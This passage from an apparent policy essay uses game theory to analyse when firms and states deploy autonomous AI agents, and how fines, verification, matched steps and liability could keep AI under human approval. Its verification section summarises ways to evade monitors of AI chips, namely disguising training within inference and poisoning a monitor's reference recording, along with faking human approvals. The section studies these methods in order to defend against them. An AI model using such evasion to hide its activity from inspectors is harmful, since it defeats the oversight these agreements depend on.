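| Every deployer pays a fine of 4 | −1 | 0 | −8 | −7 | Harmony |

A fine of 2 is too small to deter either shop, so both deploy and pay it. Any fine above 3 on every deployer produces harmony, and a government can impose one on the shops in its own country.

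Two rival states have no government above them to enforce a pact. If one breaks it, the other can respond with sanctions, but if both break it, neither is likely to punish the other. The penalty therefore works like a fine on a lone deployer, which only turns the game into a stag hunt, where each side must still be 75 percent sure that the other will hold back. If the lone deployer instead pays the 4 to its rival, the rival gets −3 by holding back and −4 by deploying too, so the fear of being left behind is also no longer a reason to deploy.

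Paying each shop 4 to keep its engineers in charge would also produce harmony, but taxpayers would have to pay 8 a year for as long as the policy worked. With a fine that everybody avoids, they would pay only for inspections. If inspectors catch only half of all deployers, the fine has to be above 6 to deter anyone.

Sharing the winner's gains also changes the payoffs, as in Tan's model of a shared catastrophe. *The Tragedy of Productivity* points out that firms would have to bind themselves before competitive pressure builds, and that sharing profits does nothing about military power or political influence.

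### Stag hunt: give each side reason to trust the other

In a stag hunt, inspectors can help without punishing anyone. *The Manhattan Trap* contrasts verification with commitment devices, which change a player's payoffs. Verification doesn't change the payoffs, but a player can no longer hope to be the only one to deploy if it knows its rival will notice and deploy too.

The inspections can work even if they miss most secret deployers. In the stag hunt market, where g is 1 and l is 6, a shop must be more than 60 percent sure that its rival will restrain. Suppose the shop starts out 50 percent sure, and an inspector catches only 40 percent of secret deployers but never accuses an honest shop. A clean report on the rival makes the shop 62.5 percent sure, so it restrains.

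Small matched steps also reduce the trust each side needs. Suppose the shops divide their operations into ten equal parts and bring back human approval for one part at a time, each continuing only if the other does. A shop that trusts an unwilling rival now ends up 0.3 worse off than if it had deployed throughout. If the rival is willing, the shop gains 3.8, so the first step is worth trying if the chance of a willing rival is above about 7 percent. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), takes a similar approach, starting with confidence-building and transparency and working up to full restrictions, as past arms control agreements did.

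But openness also carries security risks. *The Manhattan Trap* draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to threaten a state's security. This problem is harder to solve for AI agents because their military and civilian uses look so alike, so *The Manhattan Trap* suggests separate agreements for narrow military systems such as autonomous drones.

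Assurance can also weaken over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI between a leading country and a follower. The pause can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing, so a secret project could catch up with the frozen frontier faster and faster, leaving less time to respond. In Gan's example, cooperation is possible for 18.9 months. Verified safety research that both sides match extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. An agreement to keep AI tool-like would leave much less time to respond from the start, because a firm can turn a model it already has into an agent within days.

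### Chicken: settle who yields

In chicken, a rule that sets whose turn it is to deploy can prevent both sides from deploying at once. In the chicken market, two shops that choose at random each have an expected payoff of −1.2. If they instead toss a coin that both can see, and only the winner deploys, that rises to 0.5. Nobody has to enforce the result, because the loser gets −2 by holding back and −4 by deploying anyway.

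Two armies might use geography instead of a coin toss. Each could let its drones operate autonomously over its own territory, while the other side kept its own drones under human control there. They would need a separate rule for disputed territory.

Compensation, such as the payment of 2.5 in the earlier example, makes yielding easier to accept. The shop that yields should ask for the money in advance, since the deployer has little reason to pay later. Such payments can also lead shops that never wanted agents to threaten to deploy them, just to be paid not to.

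Limits on irreversible commitments have to come early, because they do little good once one side has made such a commitment. For example, a treaty could require every drone to have a working recall signal, and a regulator could require shops to keep enough engineers to run their sites by hand.

A coin toss still leaves one shop's agents running, which may be bad for customers. If the harm to customers is large, a fine of more than 3 on every deployer would be better. The fine removes greed, which is the only motive to deploy in this game because fear is absent.

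### Deadlock: regulate for the people outside

In the earlier example of deadlock, g and l were both 6, and each shop bore only 1 of the 20 units of damage its agents did, so neither wanted a limit. Suppose a new law makes each shop bear 4 of the 20. Both still deploy, but each now gets −2, which is worse than if both had held back. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, and both would welcome an enforceable limit. A law too weak to stop anyone from deploying can therefore turn opponents of regulation into supporters. Once each shop bears more than 8 units, it chooses restraint regardless of what the other does.

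States are harder to regulate from outside. *The Tragedy of Productivity* cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, where both sides went from deploying dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite earlier international talks on limiting weapons. The paper concludes that limits on autonomous drones would fail even more decisively. But countries at war may lose territory if they hold back alone, so their experience is weaker evidence of what rivals at peace could agree to.

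### Can anyone check that AI is only a tool?

Research on verification has mostly addressed a different question, whether somebody is secretly training a large model. Recent results are encouraging. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply of one AI chip. From five seconds of current measurements, their software distinguished training from inference (running a finished model) and from other computing with 97 percent accuracy. One disguise, which mixed small training updates into ordinary inference, cut detection to between 48 and 88 percent. A rule based on the brief dip in power during each update restored it to at least 98 percent. The disguises they tested also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

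The monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a reference recording of only the permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, but it was vulnerable to training in the reference recording. When Kimpson added 18 short stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training. It still caught undisguised training, so a simple test would not have revealed the fault.

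None of this separates tools from agents, because both run as inference. The chip does the same calculations whether an engineer reads a proposed patch or a program installs it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The recordings would provide raw evidence of how the chips are used, but the paper leaves open whether that use complies with an agreement. A long series of commands a second apart would suggest that nobody was reading them, though a firm could easily add delays.

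Better measures are available in the software that connects a model to other systems. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI in use and finds that 15 already have commercial components. These include gates that check an agent's actions against a policy, isolated environments for running code, and cryptographic signatures on a model's requests to use other software. A company that rents out a model could require human approval for such requests and keep the records.

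A signature can show what the model requested, but not that anyone read the request. To check, an auditor could compare the number of approvals with the hours worked. If a shop's engineers approved 20,000 steps in 50 hours, they spent an average of nine seconds on each. The auditor could also plant 20 faulty patches. If the engineers normally catch 30 percent of errors, the chance that they would miss all 20 is less than one in 1,000.

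These checks work only if the firm depends on a provider that keeps honest records. Ansari finds none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a state that runs models on its own hardware, and rates 17 of them inadequate. Small deployments are hard to catch as well. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
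- devices that tap the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure signals such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

These measures were designed for activities that use thousands of chips for months. Sensors could miss a small deployment because it falls within their margin of error, and few people would know enough to report it. Taps and secure chips might do better, but both need much more research before they can withstand a determined cheat, while the layers that rely on people could start sooner.

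Firms have trouble finding agents even on their own computers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes that an agent can be a short script that calls a model over the internet. The paper's detector has to combine several weak signals to find one. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) adds that outsiders see different traces depending on whether people use an agent through a website, run it on their own machines or use it as part of another product.

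| Use of AI | Who could check for human approval | How a firm or state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Rented model | The provider or an auditor with its records | Approve requests without reading them |
| Downloaded model | Inspectors or whistleblowers inside the firm | Run agents on undeclared computers |
| Military drones | Intelligence services, with difficulty | Change the software or the orders |

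*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. It also suggests keeping a model in its data centre and monitoring its use there, but it is too late to do this for models that anyone can already download. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes certificates in which an independent body states how much autonomy an agent may have, given its model, instructions, tools and surroundings. An insurer could ask a shop for a certificate, but would still need to know whether the shop had changed the agent since it was issued.

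*The Tragedy of Productivity* calls AI development fundamentally unverifiable. That looks too pessimistic for large training runs on chips that inspectors can reach, but it is close to true for a hostile state's promise to use its own models only as tools.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Two shops might sign a pact without penalties because they think they are in a stag hunt when they are really in a prisoner's dilemma. If one keeps its word and the other deploys, the shop that kept its word gets −7 instead of the −4 it would have got by deploying too. The government may also have decided, because of the pact, that no law was needed.

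The opposite mistake can be self-fulfilling. A shop in a stag hunt that wrongly expects its rival to deploy will deploy first. The rival then deploys too, and each gets −4 instead of 0.

Countries could make this mistake on a larger scale. According to *Against racing to AGI*, advocates of racing want a country to avoid rules that slow its own developers and to hold its competitors back. A frightened rival could take either policy as a reason to race too.

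Heavy enforcement can do damage even if nobody races. Suppose inspections and paperwork lower the payoff of each shop that restrains by 1, while shops that deploy avoid them. In the stag hunt market, a shop then needs to be 80 percent sure that its rival will restrain, up from 60 percent, before restraint is worthwhile. If the payoff falls by more than 2, deploying becomes the better choice even when the rival restrains, and the enforcement has turned the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

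Threats of force carry a greater danger. *The Manhattan Trap* discusses a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman reply that in a trust dilemma, leaders who understand the danger of a race may need no enforcement beyond the prospect of conflict. This is reasonable if all the leading states rank joint restraint first, but a state that would rather race alone could exploit the lack of further enforcement.

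When the players are unsure which game they are in, they can compare the cost of unnecessary penalties with the loss from leaving out necessary ones. Suppose a penalty scheme makes a lone deployer pay its rival 4, and running the scheme costs every shop 0.5, whether it deploys or not. A pact without penalties costs nothing, but in a prisoner's dilemma it collapses and leaves each shop with −4. If the pact would hold in a stag hunt, the penalties are worth their cost once the chance of a prisoner's dilemma is above 12.5 percent. If the scheme costs 3 per shop, that chance has to be above 75 percent.

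### Measures for an uncertain diagnosis

Some measures are useful in several games, though none is free.

| Measure | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken | Deadlock | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers pay for more of the harm | Ends it if the payments are large enough | Each side needs less trust | Fewer players deploy | Firms begin to want a limit | Discourages some useful agents |
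| Auditors can see approval records | Makes penalties enforceable | Builds trust | Shows who has deployed | Helps victims prove their case | Staff time and exposed secrets |
| Firms keep people who can take over | Makes a later deal easier to carry out | Lets both return to tools after a false alarm | Prevents irreversible commitment | Limits the damage | Wages for people who are rarely needed |
| Agents have access to fewer systems | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Less useful agents, and perhaps more of them |

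Making deployers pay for the harm they cause is the most widely useful of these measures, because it makes deploying less attractive in every game. But courts and insurers now make deployers pay for only part of that harm.

Approval records help most when a provider or auditor can vouch for them. To protect trade secrets, an auditor could report only whether the firm complied. Baker and colleagues also want several parties to approve any enforcement that goes through the monitoring system, so that nobody can use it to gain power over the others.

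The cost of keeping people who can take over from agents is fairly predictable. If agents would save a retailer $150,000 of engineers' time on approvals, keeping a third of that time means giving up $50,000 of the saving. The engineers also need regular practice, or they may not be able to run the site when something goes wrong.

Limiting what agents can reach can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the limits halve the damage in the stag hunt market without making agents less useful. The harm to the shop itself falls from 5 to 2.5, so n falls from 3 to 0.5, which is less than the 1 a shop gains by deploying alone. Two shops that would otherwise have held back now deploy and get −1 each, though two that would have deployed anyway are better off by 3. Doubling each deployer's share of the damage from its own agents would keep its own harm at 5 and preserve the stag hunt.

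Liability and audits are mostly unavailable for the drones. Each army can still adopt a recall signal, a maximum range and a ban on firing outside a marked area, and has reason to, because a drone that starts an unwanted battle hurts its owner too. Even a recall signal carries a military risk, since an enemy may learn to jam or imitate it.
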